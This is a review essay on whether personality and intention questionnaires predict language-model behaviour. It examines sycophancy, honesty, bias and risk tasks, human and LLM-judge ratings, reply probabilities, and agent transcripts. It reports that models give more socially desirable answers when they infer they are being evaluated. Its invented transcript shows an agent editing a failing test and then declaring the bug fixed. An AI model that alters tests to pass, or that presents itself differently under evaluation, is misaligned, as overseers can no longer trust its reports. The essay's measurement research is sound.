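Kocielnik and colleagues cite a human meta-analysis in which intentions correlated with behaviour at about .47, well above the usual figure for a broad trait. For each task, they wrote 13 statements about intention and the three beliefs, and the model rates each statement from 1 to 7. One statement for the card task begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then names the game and its next 20 rounds. A Big Five item such as "worries a lot" does not specify a game, strategy or occasion.

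The model rates the statements for one of two strategies at a time:

| Task | One strategy | The other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Card task | Loss-averse | Gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgement | Deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Calibrated confidence | Keeping confidence stable |
| Bias | Unbiased sorting | Fast, intuitive sorting |

The behavioural score measures how closely the model then followed the strategy in its questionnaire. A model that turns few cards scores high with the loss-averse questionnaire and low with the gain-seeking one.

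The main experiment used 27 combinations of sampling settings, much as Han and colleagues' study did, and two strategies, so each model contributed 54 pairs of scores. The researchers calculated a correlation for each model, then averaged the correlations across models. They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, where the model could still see its answers, and once with them in separate conversations. The prompts contained no instruction to be consistent.

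### Results in one conversation and in two

The table shows the average correlations. For the task-specific questions, it uses the scale that Kocielnik and colleagues feature in their main results for each task.

| Task | Task-specific, same conversation | Task-specific, separate conversations | Stronger Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
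| Card task | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.09 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the task-specific scales had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour on the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks. This is within the range the researchers give for how well people's intentions predict their behaviour. Without honesty, the average is .26. The Big Five did much worse. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

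Separate conversations are the more realistic test, because users of a deployed model don't usually begin by giving it a questionnaire. There, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.75 in the same conversation, .65 in separate ones) and Llama 3.3 70B (.38 and .66) had a clearly positive average across the tasks. Coherence collapsed in four of the other nine models, most of all in Qwen3 235B, whose average fell from .72 to −.14. Kocielnik and colleagues write that it collapsed in all nine, but the other five had no clearly positive average to begin with.

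The honesty result also depends on three models. In separate conversations, the correlation was .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .95 for Qwen3 235B and .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but no higher than .15 for seven others. Those three would produce an average of about .44 even if the other eight models were all at zero. For most models, then, answers to questions about confidence do little to predict how the model reports it.

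### A common cause, or priming?

A model's answers could match its behaviour for two reasons. Training may have given the model a tendency that shapes both, in which case the match should persist when the questions and the task are in separate conversations. Or the answers may influence the behaviour directly, which psychologists call priming. This could have happened in Yang and colleagues' study when the questions and the task shared a conversation.

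The average behaviour across the 11 models shows that priming was strong in two of the tasks:

| What came before the task | Cards turned | Dilemmas on which the model gave way |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| Questions about the loss-averse or independent strategy | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about the gain-seeking or deferring strategy | 18.9 | 43% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 | 17% |

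Asking the models about a gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards, although nobody told them to follow it. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither cards nor users, changed both behaviours. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering it brings values and traits into the conversation, and that these affect what the model does next. But any long list of questions might have some effect. Giving the models 44 arithmetic problems before the task would help decide between these explanations.

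The sycophancy column is the most worrying for a safety tester because the models gave way less often after every questionnaire than without one. A test that puts the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation would therefore make them look less sycophantic than they are.

### Was there nothing stable to predict?

To find out why the sycophancy correlation vanished, Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether self-reports and behaviour were each consistent between the two set-ups. Self-reported sycophancy was fairly consistent, with a correlation of .59 between the same-conversation and separate-conversation scores, but sycophantic behaviour was not (−.02). The correlation for behaviour was .41 in the card task, .45 in the honesty task and .98 in the bias task. The researchers conclude that the models' self-reports were steady but their sycophancy depended on the conversation, so there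 was no lasting tendency for the self-reports to reflect.

This claim is slightly too strong. The check compares behaviour after a questionnaire with behaviour without one. A model that never gave way after a questionnaire and always gave way without one would fail the check badly, but anyone who knew whether it had answered a questionnaire could predict its behaviour perfectly. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 come close to this pattern. They rarely gave way after the questionnaire and nearly always did without it, which produced correlations of about −.9 between the two set-ups.

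A proper test of stability would run the plain task twice, with no questionnaire either time. The study has some evidence that the results would repeat. When the models did the task in separate conversations under a range of personas, their order of sycophancy stayed almost the same from one persona to the next (an intraclass correlation of .98, where 1 is perfect consistency). So models probably do have lasting differences in how readily they give way. The experiment shows that a model's questionnaire answers don't track its behaviour across settings and strategies, but it doesn't establish whether those answers could identify the more sycophantic models.

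### How two strategies can produce a correlation

Scoring the behaviour against two opposite strategies can produce a negative correlation even if the behaviour never changes, so the bias result does not necessarily mean that models are more biased the more they intend to be unbiased.

Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 7 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3, then follows the stereotype every time. Its behavioural score will be low for the unbiased strategy and high for the intuitive one, so the correlation between its ratings and its behavioural scores will be close to −1. The average of −.59 therefore mostly reflects a real failure of self-report, in which models rate their intention to sort without bias highly and then sort with bias.

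Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlations on the bias task differently, as a sign of compensatory effort, in which trying to suppress a bias makes it stronger. They therefore count these correlations as support for their theory. They list 41 of 77 correlations as significant and in the predicted direction, and eight of those 41 are negative correlations from the bias task. But they also call the task a negative control, meaning that intentions should not predict it, and the human studies they cite usually find a weak positive correlation. A prediction that allows for both no correlation and a strong negative one is hard to refute. It would be simpler to count the task as a failure for the questionnaire, as it already counts in each model's average.

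The two strategies cause a related problem in the honesty and sycophancy tasks. When plotted, the scores form two separate clusters, one for each strategy. Only the card task showed a steady trend within each cluster. In the other tasks, a model's 54 pairs of scores amount to little more than a single comparison of whether the strategy it rated higher also got the higher behavioural score. Even if answers and behaviour were unrelated, the two would match about half the time, and with tightly packed clusters the resulting correlation would nearly always look highly significant. The researchers assumed that only 2.5 per cent of correlations would be significantly positive by chance, but the true rate is therefore much higher.

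For honesty, the correlation was still positive more often than chance would predict, in 10 of the 11 models, though barely in one. But as Kocielnik and colleagues point out, the two honesty strategies, calibration and stability, are not opposites, so each needs its own scoring rule. If the calibration rule happened to give higher scores than the stability rule, and most models also preferred calibration, the correlation would be positive without any link between answers and behaviour.

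The researchers try to remove such effects by taking the difference between the model's ratings of the two strategies in each setting and correlating it with the difference in behaviour. The card task passes this check with a correlation of .46, while the correlation for sycophancy falls to −.02. However, for these tasks they use the raw behaviour rather than the score for following the strategy, which changes what the check measures.

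Suppose intentions predicted card choices perfectly, with each extra point of intention to avoid losses removing two cards and each extra point of intention to seek gains adding two. If the model rates both strategies at 6 in one setting and both at 4 in another, the difference in ratings is zero in both settings, but the gap between the bold and cautious numbers of cards is eight cards wider in the first. The check could therefore fail even when the relationship is perfect, and passing it isn't good evidence of a perfect relationship either. Calculating the correlation within each strategy would be better.

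### Which scale should count?

The researchers also had to choose which of several scales to report for each task. According to the main text, theory pairs the card task with perceived control and honesty with attitude. An appendix reverses this, pairing risk-taking with attitude and honesty with control. The difference matters for the card task, where attitude predicted behaviour at only .02, perceived control at .14 and intention at .22. The main results use the .22, which one table wrongly attributes to perceived control.

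For sycophancy, theory favours the subjective norm, which reached .19 in the same conversation, but the reported .47 is for intention. Preferring intention is reasonable because the human benchmark, also .47, is for intention too. Across the three tasks, the average is about .43 with intention and about .36 with the scales that the main text pairs with each task. The choice of scale therefore makes a large difference to individual tasks but doesn't create the overall result.

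### Did the Big Five get a fair test?

Big Five scores probably could not have predicted behaviour in the main experiment. When a model took the questionnaire twice with the same settings, in two different conversations, the correlation between its scores was only .01 to .10, depending on the trait, so the small differences in scores between settings were almost entirely noise.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the Big Five scales are reliable because their items correlate well with each other, especially when models are given personas, but these correlations show only that a model's answers agree within one sitting. The task-specific questions also benefited from the two strategies, which produced large differences in both ratings and scores. The Big Five questionnaire has only one version, so its scores could vary only with the settings.

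Personas made some of the Big Five scores more repeatable. For openness, the correlation between two administrations rose from .01 to .61. Openness then correlated .21 with the number of cards turned in the same conversation, compared with .13 for the intention scale. This is one result among several, and the correlations for the other Big Five traits in the comparison stayed close to zero. Still, it suggests that the Big Five failed partly because, without personas, there were no stable differences to measure.

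A broad trait might also be more useful for comparing models. Models that described themselves as more neurotic turned fewer cards on average, as theory predicts, with a slope of .63 in standard-deviation units. However, this was one of eight such comparisons among only 11 models, and the only other significant result contradicted theory.

The comparison between models didn't test the task-specific scales fairly either. If the two behavioural scores add up to 1, as the researchers' description implies, a model that gives way on 20 per cent of dilemmas scores .20 for deferring and .80 for independence, an average of .50. A model that gives way on 80 per cent also averages .50. Unless the questionnaire changes the behaviour, averaging over both strategies hides the difference that someone choosing a model would want to know. A fair test would have to compare the raw rates at which models give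 way.

### Do personas restore the link?

Sampling settings do little to vary a model's behaviour, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who plays video games. The personas made the models' answers steadier between conversations, with the correlation for intention rising from .53 to .67. But the answers didn't predict behaviour much better. In separate conversations, the correlation rose slightly for sycophancy, from −.07 to .09, and fell for honesty, from .53 to .38. The correlations for the card and bias tasks hardly changed, and no model gained a positive link that it had lacked before.

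This is a fairly weak test, though, because most of the personas have no obvious bearing on the tasks. It isn't clear, for example, whether a discus thrower would defer to users. Han and colleagues' personas are more informative, since they describe the trait itself. Prompts that described an agreeable character greatly raised self-reported agreeableness in all three formats tested, but the models' sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

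### Is a question about the task still a trait measure?

A statement such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy" in a particular card game is closer to a forecast than to a description of character. If the forecast is right, we learn how the model behaves in that game. To count as a trait measure, the statement would also have to predict other kinds of risk-taking. The steering experiments give reason to doubt that it would, because changing a model's card choices by intervening on its internals had almost no effect on its choices in the balloon task.

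A forecast can be useful without measuring a trait, but only if the behaviour is harder to observe than the answer. The card game is easy to observe. The whole experiment, with about 103,000 calls to the models, cost around $200, so anyone who wants to know how a model plays can have it play. Questions would be more valuable for behaviour that is rare or dangerous to provoke, such as an agent deleting a company's files. But good results when the questions and the task share a conversation don't justify trusting the answers in those cases, because much of the agreement comes from the questions changing the behaviour.

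Scales can also fail to predict behaviour when their items are about things that models actually do. The items in Contreras's questionnaire were more specific than those in the Big Five but didn't name a particular task, so they are a reasonable test of intermediate specificity. Four of the five scales predicted neither human ratings nor objective measures of behaviour, and the fifth, verbosity, was a partial exception. Contreras suggests that models may adopt a "survey-taking" persona when they answer such questions. If so, making the questions more specific won't necessarily help.

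A useful trait measure is still most likely to come from items that describe a specific behaviour without naming the task. A researcher could write items about giving way to a user who disagrees, without mentioning moral dilemmas, and put them to several dozen models. In separate conversations, the same models would face a user who disputes a moral judgement, a correct fact and a sound piece of code. If the scores predicted which models gave way most often in all three situations, the items would measure a narrow but real disposition. If they predicted this only for the moral dilemmas, the items would be an indirect measure of behaviour on that one task.

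## Can ratings of a model's free text serve as the criterion?

Most people use a language model by asking it for something and reading the reply, not by playing games or gambling with it. Ratings of those replies are an attractive criterion because they cover ordinary use and because raters don't need to know the model's questionnaire score. But a rater has to turn text into a number, which introduces errors that a count of cards or dollars doesn't have.

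### From a reply to a score

The researcher first needs prompts that let a model show a trait without telling it to. Contreras used 20, written in the casual style of real users, with four for each of five traits. One asks for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. A guarded model may refuse or keep the details vague. Another asks how many litter boxes two cats need. One sentence is enough, but a model may add more.

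The five traits came from the questionnaire answers themselves. Contreras ran a factor analysis, which groups items that respondents answer in similar ways, on the 240 agreement items and kept the 100 that belonged clearly to one group:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and erring on the side of caution
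- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

Each of the 25 models answered every prompt five times, producing 2,500 replies. Paying people to read them all would have been expensive, so the 151 human raters rated a sample of 300 that included every model and every prompt. Raters read the whole exchange and rated their agreement with one statement per trait from 1 to 5. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Some raters, chosen at random, saw a reversed version. Before starting, everyone rated two practice replies and saw how their ratings compared with reference ratings.

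People often rate the same reply differently. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in replies' average ratings comes from the replies rather than from who rated them. It was only .18 for responsiveness and reached .43 for guardedness. Averaging all of a model's ratings cancels much of the disagreement, and the reliability of the models' average scores was between .31 and .62.

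Averaging ratings can't remove an error that the raters share. If most people mistake a short answer for a reluctant one, more raters will only measure that mistake more precisely.

Contreras also had three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score the full set of replies on the same statements. None of them rated a model from its own developer, because judges tend to favour text like their own. The judges agreed well on guardedness (average correlation .83) but poorly on deference (.32). It is often unclear whether a reply that simply does what the user asked is deferential.

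### When one prompt shapes both measures

In an earlier use of free text, Serapio-García and colleagues (*Personality traits in large language models*, 2025) prompted models to adopt personas with specified traits. The models answered questionnaires and wrote social media posts as these personas, and the researchers used software to score the personality in the posts. Contreras reports that the persona prompts changed the generated text in the expected direction.

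When the same prompt sets a model's personality for both the questionnaire and the writing task, high agreement between the two may show only that the prompt shaped both. A model whose prompt describes it as extremely talkative will agree that it is the life of the party, then write a post about parties. Anyone who had read the prompt could have predicted the post without the questionnaire.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) add in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that the findings could depend on which personas the researchers chose. A set of extreme personas will produce higher correlations than a set of ordinary ones.

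A stricter test would hold the instruction constant. A researcher could write 30 personas that are all "fairly talkative" but differ in age, job and interests, then check whether those with higher extraversion scores write more talkative posts. If they do, the questionnaire measures something beyond the instructed level of talkativeness.

### What the ratings of 25 models showed

Contreras avoided this problem by using no personas and comparing different models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

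| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

Questionnaire scores predicted the human ratings weakly at best. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored slightly below the average model for guardedness on the questionnaire, but the human raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above average.

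Contreras argues that the ratings can't be mere noise, because humans and judges agreed with each other at .51. That figure needs checking, because the correlations between humans and judges average only about .04 when calculated from the standardised scores the paper prints for every model. For responsiveness, the printed scores give about .10 instead of .59. The self-report and human columns reproduce the reported results much more closely, so the most likely explanation is an error in the printed judge scores. Other researchers can check this using the data Contreras has released. In any case, the human ratings have some independent support, since two random halves of them agree with each other.

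#### Did the raters see guardedness?

The human ratings of guardedness were the most reliable, but they may have measured something other than guardedness. Across the 25 models, the printed human scores for guardedness and responsiveness correlate at about −.75, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro was rated both the most guarded and the least responsive. The two traits are only weakly related in the models' self-reports. The −.14 correlation between self-reported and human-rated guardedness, which Contreras calls the most informative of the null results, may therefore be weaker evidence against self-report than the reliability of the ratings suggests.

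The wording of the statement may explain this. A reply can "hold back from fully engaging" because the model is cautious or because the answer is thin, but many of the questionnaire items are about refusing requests that somebody might misuse. Each rater also scored all five statements for the same reply, so a rater who disliked an answer could mark it down on all of them. This halo effect is a form of criterion contamination, and it would weaken the correlation with self-reported caution even if the self-reports were accurate.

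Most of the prompts also gave the models no reason to be cautious. When Contreras used only the four prompts aimed at guardedness, the correlation with self-report rose to .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. That could easily be chance. The corresponding figure for responsiveness was −.42, although the ratings on its four prompts had a reliability of about zero. Still, the study would be worth repeating with a statement that mentions caution and several dozen prompts that tempt a model to hold back.

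#### Is verbosity an exception?

Verbosity was the only trait with a sizeable correlation between self-report and human ratings, at .40, but the interval was wide, from −.18 to .70. When Contreras calculated the correlation within each prompt, it was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts and averaged .22, which is unlikely to be chance.

However, the result across models depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as far less verbose than the rest (3.7 standard deviations below the average). The raters also found it terse. The printed scores give a correlation of .35 for all 25 models, slightly below the reported figure, but only about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras dropped each developer's models in turn and found correlations between .20 and .47, but did not report the effect of dropping single models. The questionnaire was useful for identifying one unusually terse model,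 but there is little evidence that it can rank the other 24.

### Counting words instead of asking raters

Some traits affect features of the text that a computer can count. Contreras counted the words in every reply, along with disclaimers such as "keep in mind", offers of further help, refusal phrases, formatting and exclamation marks. These counts involve no judgement, so a halo effect can't bias them.

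Measures of the text itself supported self-report little more than the raters' scores did. Self-reported verbosity correlated .12 with the number of words, .26 with disclaimers and .35 with offers of help. Only the last correlation had an interval that excluded zero, and it barely did (.01 to .64). Self-reported responsiveness had almost no correlation with the amount of formatting (.09).

A word count is exact but an imperfect measure of verbosity. Contreras averaged reply length over all 20 prompts, including requests for a fairy tale and a scene from a novel, where a long reply isn't padding. Length on the four factual questions would be closer to what the questionnaire covers, because the user wants only a sentence there and anything more is extra.

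The refusal phrases show why a count needs its own validation. Contreras listed phrases such as "I can't" and advice to consult a doctor or lawyer, then checked the count against human ratings of guardedness. The correlation was −.42, so models that used these phrases more tended to be rated less guarded. The prompts mostly invited degrees of caution rather than outright refusal, and Contreras thinks the list picked up polite deflections. For example, one prompt asks how magic mushrooms affect depression, and the count would treat a detailed answer as a refusal if it also suggested talking to a doctor.

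Contreras therefore did not interpret the refusal count. Self-reported guardedness correlated .39 with that count, and a researcher without human ratings might have reported the correlation as encouraging evidence for the questionnaire.

### When the rater is also a language model

LLM judges are far cheaper than human raters, and many researchers now rely on them. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, so researchers using only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked fairly well for this trait.

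Contreras suggests that judges and self-reports may share a bias. Training could teach many models a similar style for sounding like a helpful assistant. A model trained this way would describe itself as responsive and write in that style, and a judge trained this way would rate the style highly. Human readers might care more about whether the reply solved the problem. The bias doesn't seem to come from obvious features of the text, because the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings remained high (.67) after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

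#### How strong is the evidence for a shared bias?

Contreras compared the two correlations with self-report, .53 and .18, using Steiger's test, which is designed for correlations that share a variable. The difference was significant (p = .042). But this was the comparison that stood out among five, one for each trait. If there were no real differences and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching the .05 level would be about 23 per cent. Contreras notes that the result would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

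The other test asks whether a single underlying quality could explain all three correlations. Suppose responsiveness is one real quality, and that self-report, human ratings and judges' ratings correlate with it at *a*, *b* and *c*. If they have nothing else in common, the correlations between them are:

- self-report and humans: *ab*
- self-report and judges: *ac*
- humans and judges: *bc*

Multiplying the last two gives *abc*², which can't be larger than *ab*, because *c*² is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and human ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed value of .18 is lower, as we would expect if judges' ratings and self-reports shared something that human ratings don't. But with 25 models, the 95 per cent interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single quality could still explain the correlations.

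Noise in the human ratings may also explain part of the difference. The judges' scores come from 100 replies per model, while the human scores come from a median of 37 ratings. Even if humans and judges measured exactly the same thing, this noise would reduce a correlation of .53 to about .36. Contreras could make the comparison fairer by using only the judges' ratings of the 300 replies that people also rated. The printed scores add further doubt because they give a correlation of about .24 between self-report and judges.

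The same caution applies to Contreras's conclusion that judges rate verbosity almost entirely by length, while people give length moderate weight. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings. But the human ratings had a reliability of only .31, and correcting for that raises their correlation to about .79, not much lower than the judges'.

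The shared bias is unproven, but it is plausible enough that a questionnaire shouldn't be validated against LLM judges alone. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they may all have learned the same idea of a good assistant, and their agreement could then be mistaken for accuracy. Having judges rate only other developers' models removes bias towards related models, but not the bias that all the judges share. Researchers also need human ratings of at least some of the same replies.

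#### Observer agents

Huang and Hadfi's observer reports, which predicted some of their agents' moves in economic games, are a more elaborate version of an LLM judge's ratings. The observers talked with an agent before rating it, so they had more evidence than a single reply provides. An observer can ask a follow-up question or disagree and see how the agent responds, much as a human acquaintance might.

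The method has the weaknesses of both personas and judges. An agent whose instructions call it warm will sound warm, and an observer that has learned the same associations will recognise that adjective in its replies. The observer also affects the behaviour it rates, since a friendly partner tends to get friendly replies. Researchers could reduce these problems by having observers follow a fixed script, using observers from several developers, and asking people to rate a sample of the same conversations.

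Another approach is to ask a chatbot's users. Zou and colleagues (2025) studied the traits that users perceived in chatbots. Users who have held a whole conversation are more like Funder's informants than raters who have read a single reply. But users bring their own topics and moods, so a study that compares models this way needs to randomly assign users to models.

### Measuring which replies a model is likely to write

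Researchers can also avoid rating new text. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, started with replies whose link to a trait was already known and measured how likely each model was to write them. They argue that labelling free text with traits produces too many errors.

The Value Portrait dataset has 104 queries from sources such as chatbot logs and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and completed questionnaires on the Big Five and on ten basic values, such as security and power. A reply counted as extraverted if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with the raters' extraversion scores.

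A language model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply. Song and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each trait to get a profile of the model, then compared it with the questionnaire profile. The table shows the average rank correlations for eight open models.

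| Profiles compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than with the replies. But unlike Contreras's, these correlations compare traits within one model, to see whether its highest trait on the questionnaire is also its highest in the replies. They don't show whether a model that scores higher on extraversion than other models is more likely to write extraverted replies.

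Ranking traits within a model is also difficult because each trait has its own set of replies, and every extra token makes a reply less likely. If the average token has a probability of one half, a reply that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. A trait with long replies would therefore look weak in every model. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per token, and the questionnaires still agreed better with each other than with the replies. Averaging removes the effect of length but not of unusual wording. Comparing models on the same replies would remove both effects, since a long or oddly worded reply is less likely in every model.

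Song and colleagues checked that the dataset works for people. In a held-out group of participants, questionnaire profiles predicted which replies each person identified with. But identifying with a reply is another kind of self-report, because the participants didn't write anything. The check shows that people describe themselves consistently in two formats, which is a lower standard than the models had to meet.

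The experiment also bears on personas. When Song and colleagues gave models demographic descriptions, the questionnaire scores changed in ways that matched differences between real groups of people, but the probabilities of the replies did not change in this way. These prompts described a kind of person without naming a trait. Text may follow a persona reliably only when the prompt specifies what the text should be like.

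### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung and colleagues chose criteria closer to the harm that a user might suffer. They gave 17 models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and then three ordinary writing tasks. (One model couldn't follow the task instructions, so the comparisons cover 16.)

For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. Jung and colleagues counted words from five lists. Three lists contain words that people use more often for men, such as "confident" and "brilliant", and two contain words used more often for women, such as "warm" and "diligent". The score compares the odds of these words in the two sets of letters. A score above 1 means the words follow the stereotype.

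Models with higher sexism scores on the questionnaire tended to write less stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low questionnaire score but used many words about warmth to describe women. For racism too, the models that looked worst in the task looked best on the questionnaire.

However, the letter score is flawed because one of the lists for women includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The count includes both "her work" and "I recommend her" in a letter about Kelly, but misses "his work" in a letter about Joseph. Suppose two 300-word letters differ only in their pronouns, and each has 12 other words from the list, 15 possessive pronouns and 3 object pronouns. Joseph's letter has 15 listed words and Kelly's has 30. The odds are 15/285 and 30/270, so the ratio is 2.1 even though the letters describe the two candidates identically. If the other four lists each had a ratio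 of 1, the overall score would be about 1.2. The models in the study scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so grammar may explain a fair part of their apparent sexism. A model that uses more pronouns would also seem more sexist.

In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who said they were white or black. The score is the difference in average prosperity between the areas recommended to the two groups. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose steadily with size, from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. The smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.01.

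The small model is probably not less prejudiced. To steer black users towards poorer areas, a model needs information about which areas are poorer, and a very small model may lack it. Larger models may also be better at detecting that a question about race calls for a careful answer. Differences in knowledge alone could then produce a negative correlation between the questionnaire and the task. Researchers could test this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, to rank the neighbourhoods by income.

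The recommendations are still unacceptable. The largest Qwen 2.5 model directs black users who ask where to live to poorer areas than it does white users, whatever the reason. For someone deciding whether to use the model in a housing service, the task measures the behaviour that matters, and relying on a reassuring questionnaire score would be dangerous. The knowledge problem arises only if we treat the task score as a measure of an attitude that the model would show elsewhere.

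In the moral task, models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a value such as loyalty or care, and its judgements matched human labels for 88 of 100 answers. For each of the five values, the correlation between the advice and the questionnaire score was weakly positive or negative. But the questionnaire scores did correlate with one another. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (.47), as people do. A researcher who checked only the correlations between questionnaires would have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

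### Is free text behaviour or self-presentation?

A sceptic might say that these studies compare two sets of responses that share a bias towards what people approve of. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work on several families of models whose Big Five answers became more socially desirable once the models could infer that they were being evaluated. Contreras cites a study by Salecha and colleagues in which the shift reached 1.2 standard deviations. Training also shapes ordinary replies. A model may write warmly to users, and agree with questionnaire items about warmth, because warm replies earned approval during training.

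Some evidence suggests that the two settings differ in this respect. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items contain obvious clues to the trait they measure, while everyday queries and replies contain far fewer. When they reworded the items to hide the clues, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. This suggests that part of a model's consistent self-description comes from recognising what each item is about. A user who asks about litter boxes gives the model no such clue. Also, if questionnaire answers and replies to users were the same performance, they should agree more than they do.

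The opposite view is that a chatbot's text is its behaviour, because writing is what a chatbot does. When a model refuses to write the scene about the fake licence, the user is left without the scene, so the refusal is an act rather than a claim about the model's own caution. Similarly, a long answer to a short question takes time to read whether or not the model has an underlying tendency to be verbose. On this view, asking whether the reply reveals the model's real character adds nothing, since the user only ever sees the reply.

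Ratings of free text seem a suitable criterion for traits that consist in the text's effect on its reader. Verbosity and guardedness are such traits, and so is bias in a reference letter, because an employer will read it. Ratings are much less convincing as a criterion for traits such as honesty or concern for the user, which a model can claim in a reply without showing them. One of Contreras's prompts comes from someone who plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. A model could promise its honest opinion, praise the plan, and still seem frank to a rater.

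Researchers can reduce this problem by asking raters about the content of a reply instead of their impression of its author. A show of frankness is less likely to sway a rater's answer to "Does the reply say that boiling will spoil the steak?" than to "Was the AI honest?" Researchers could also delete every sentence in which the model describes itself, have new raters score the rest, and check whether the models rank in the same order. If the order changes, the original ratings partly reflected how the models described themselves.

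Neither precaution helps when the text only states what the model would do. If a model tells a user that it would never delete a file without asking, raters can all agree that the reply sounds careful. To test whether the model does ask, researchers have to give it files it can delete and record what it does.

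## Can agent transcripts serve as the criterion?

An agent's transcript shows whether it asked before deleting a file, regardless of how the model describes itself. People who test agents on benchmarks often publish the full transcripts, so a researcher can measure behaviour without designing any tasks. But those runs were not designed to compare models' traits. The models did different tasks with different software, and either could explain a difference in their behaviour.

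### What a transcript contains

At each step of a transcript, the model writes some text and usually calls a tool to open a file or run a command. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, carries out the call and returns the result. In this invented example, an agent fixes a program that misreads dates.

| Step | What the agent writes | What it does | Labels |
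|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll read the error log first, then check the date parser." | Opens the log | Planning, executing |
| 2 | "The parser read 03/04 as 4 March, but our dates put the month first." | Opens the parser's code | Reasoning, executing |
| 3 | "Next I'll swap the order and run the tests." | Edits the code and runs the tests | Planning, executing |
| 4 | "Great, 11 of 12 tests pass, but one still fails." | Opens the failing test | Evaluating, executing |
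| 5 | "I'll correct the date that test expects and run everything again." | Edits the test and runs them all | Planning, executing |
| 6 | "All 12 tests pass now, so the bug is fixed." | Ends the run | Evaluating, executing |

The labels come from Act-ONOMY, a scheme that Gao, Sun and colleagues built from descriptions of agents in research papers (*How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, 2026). It has 10 groups of actions, divided into 46 narrower groups. Planning means deciding what to do next, reasoning means working on information the agent already has, and evaluating means judging a result.

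Zhao and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B pick out up to three short quotes from each step of a transcript and label each quote using the scheme. They then calculated 211 features from the labels. Some features are frequencies. In the example, planning accounts for 3 of the 12 labels, or 25 per cent. Other features measure how often one action follows another in the next step. The agent evaluates in step 4 and plans in step 5, and step 6 is the last, so evaluating is followed by planning whenever there is a next step. Planning is followed by evaluating in two cases out of three. Further features record which actions occur in the same step and whether an action comes early or late in the run.

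Another 107 features come from the agent's choice of words. After removing code and file paths, the researchers ran the text through LIWC-22, a program that sorts English words into categories and reports the percentage in each. Three of the example's 65 words are "I'll" (4.6 per cent first-person singular) and one is "our" (1.5 per cent first-person plural).

### Removing the effects of task and harness

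Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 transcripts from 21 benchmarks. They excluded, among others, transcripts from models outside their target list, runs with several agents and runs too short to label, then kept at most 30 transcripts for each combination of model, type of task and harness. The remaining 27,803 transcripts cover 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task.

The cap limits how much the largest collections contribute. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, supplied 65,915 of the original transcripts but only 90 of the final ones. The two collections of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line, together still make up 51 per cent of the final sample, although the researchers write that no single source dominates it.

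An agent's instructions can produce what looks like a trait. When Gao and colleagues labelled 100 transcripts from each of three agent systems, evaluating was most common in the system that solved mathematics problems. They suggest this is partly because of instructions to verify the answers. The other two systems both repaired software, yet executing made up 29.5 per cent of the labels in one and 17.3 per cent in the other.

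To correct for such differences, Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression to each feature, with separate terms for the task, the harness and the model. They then calculated

adjusted value = observed value − (task effect + harness effect) + average of those combined effects.

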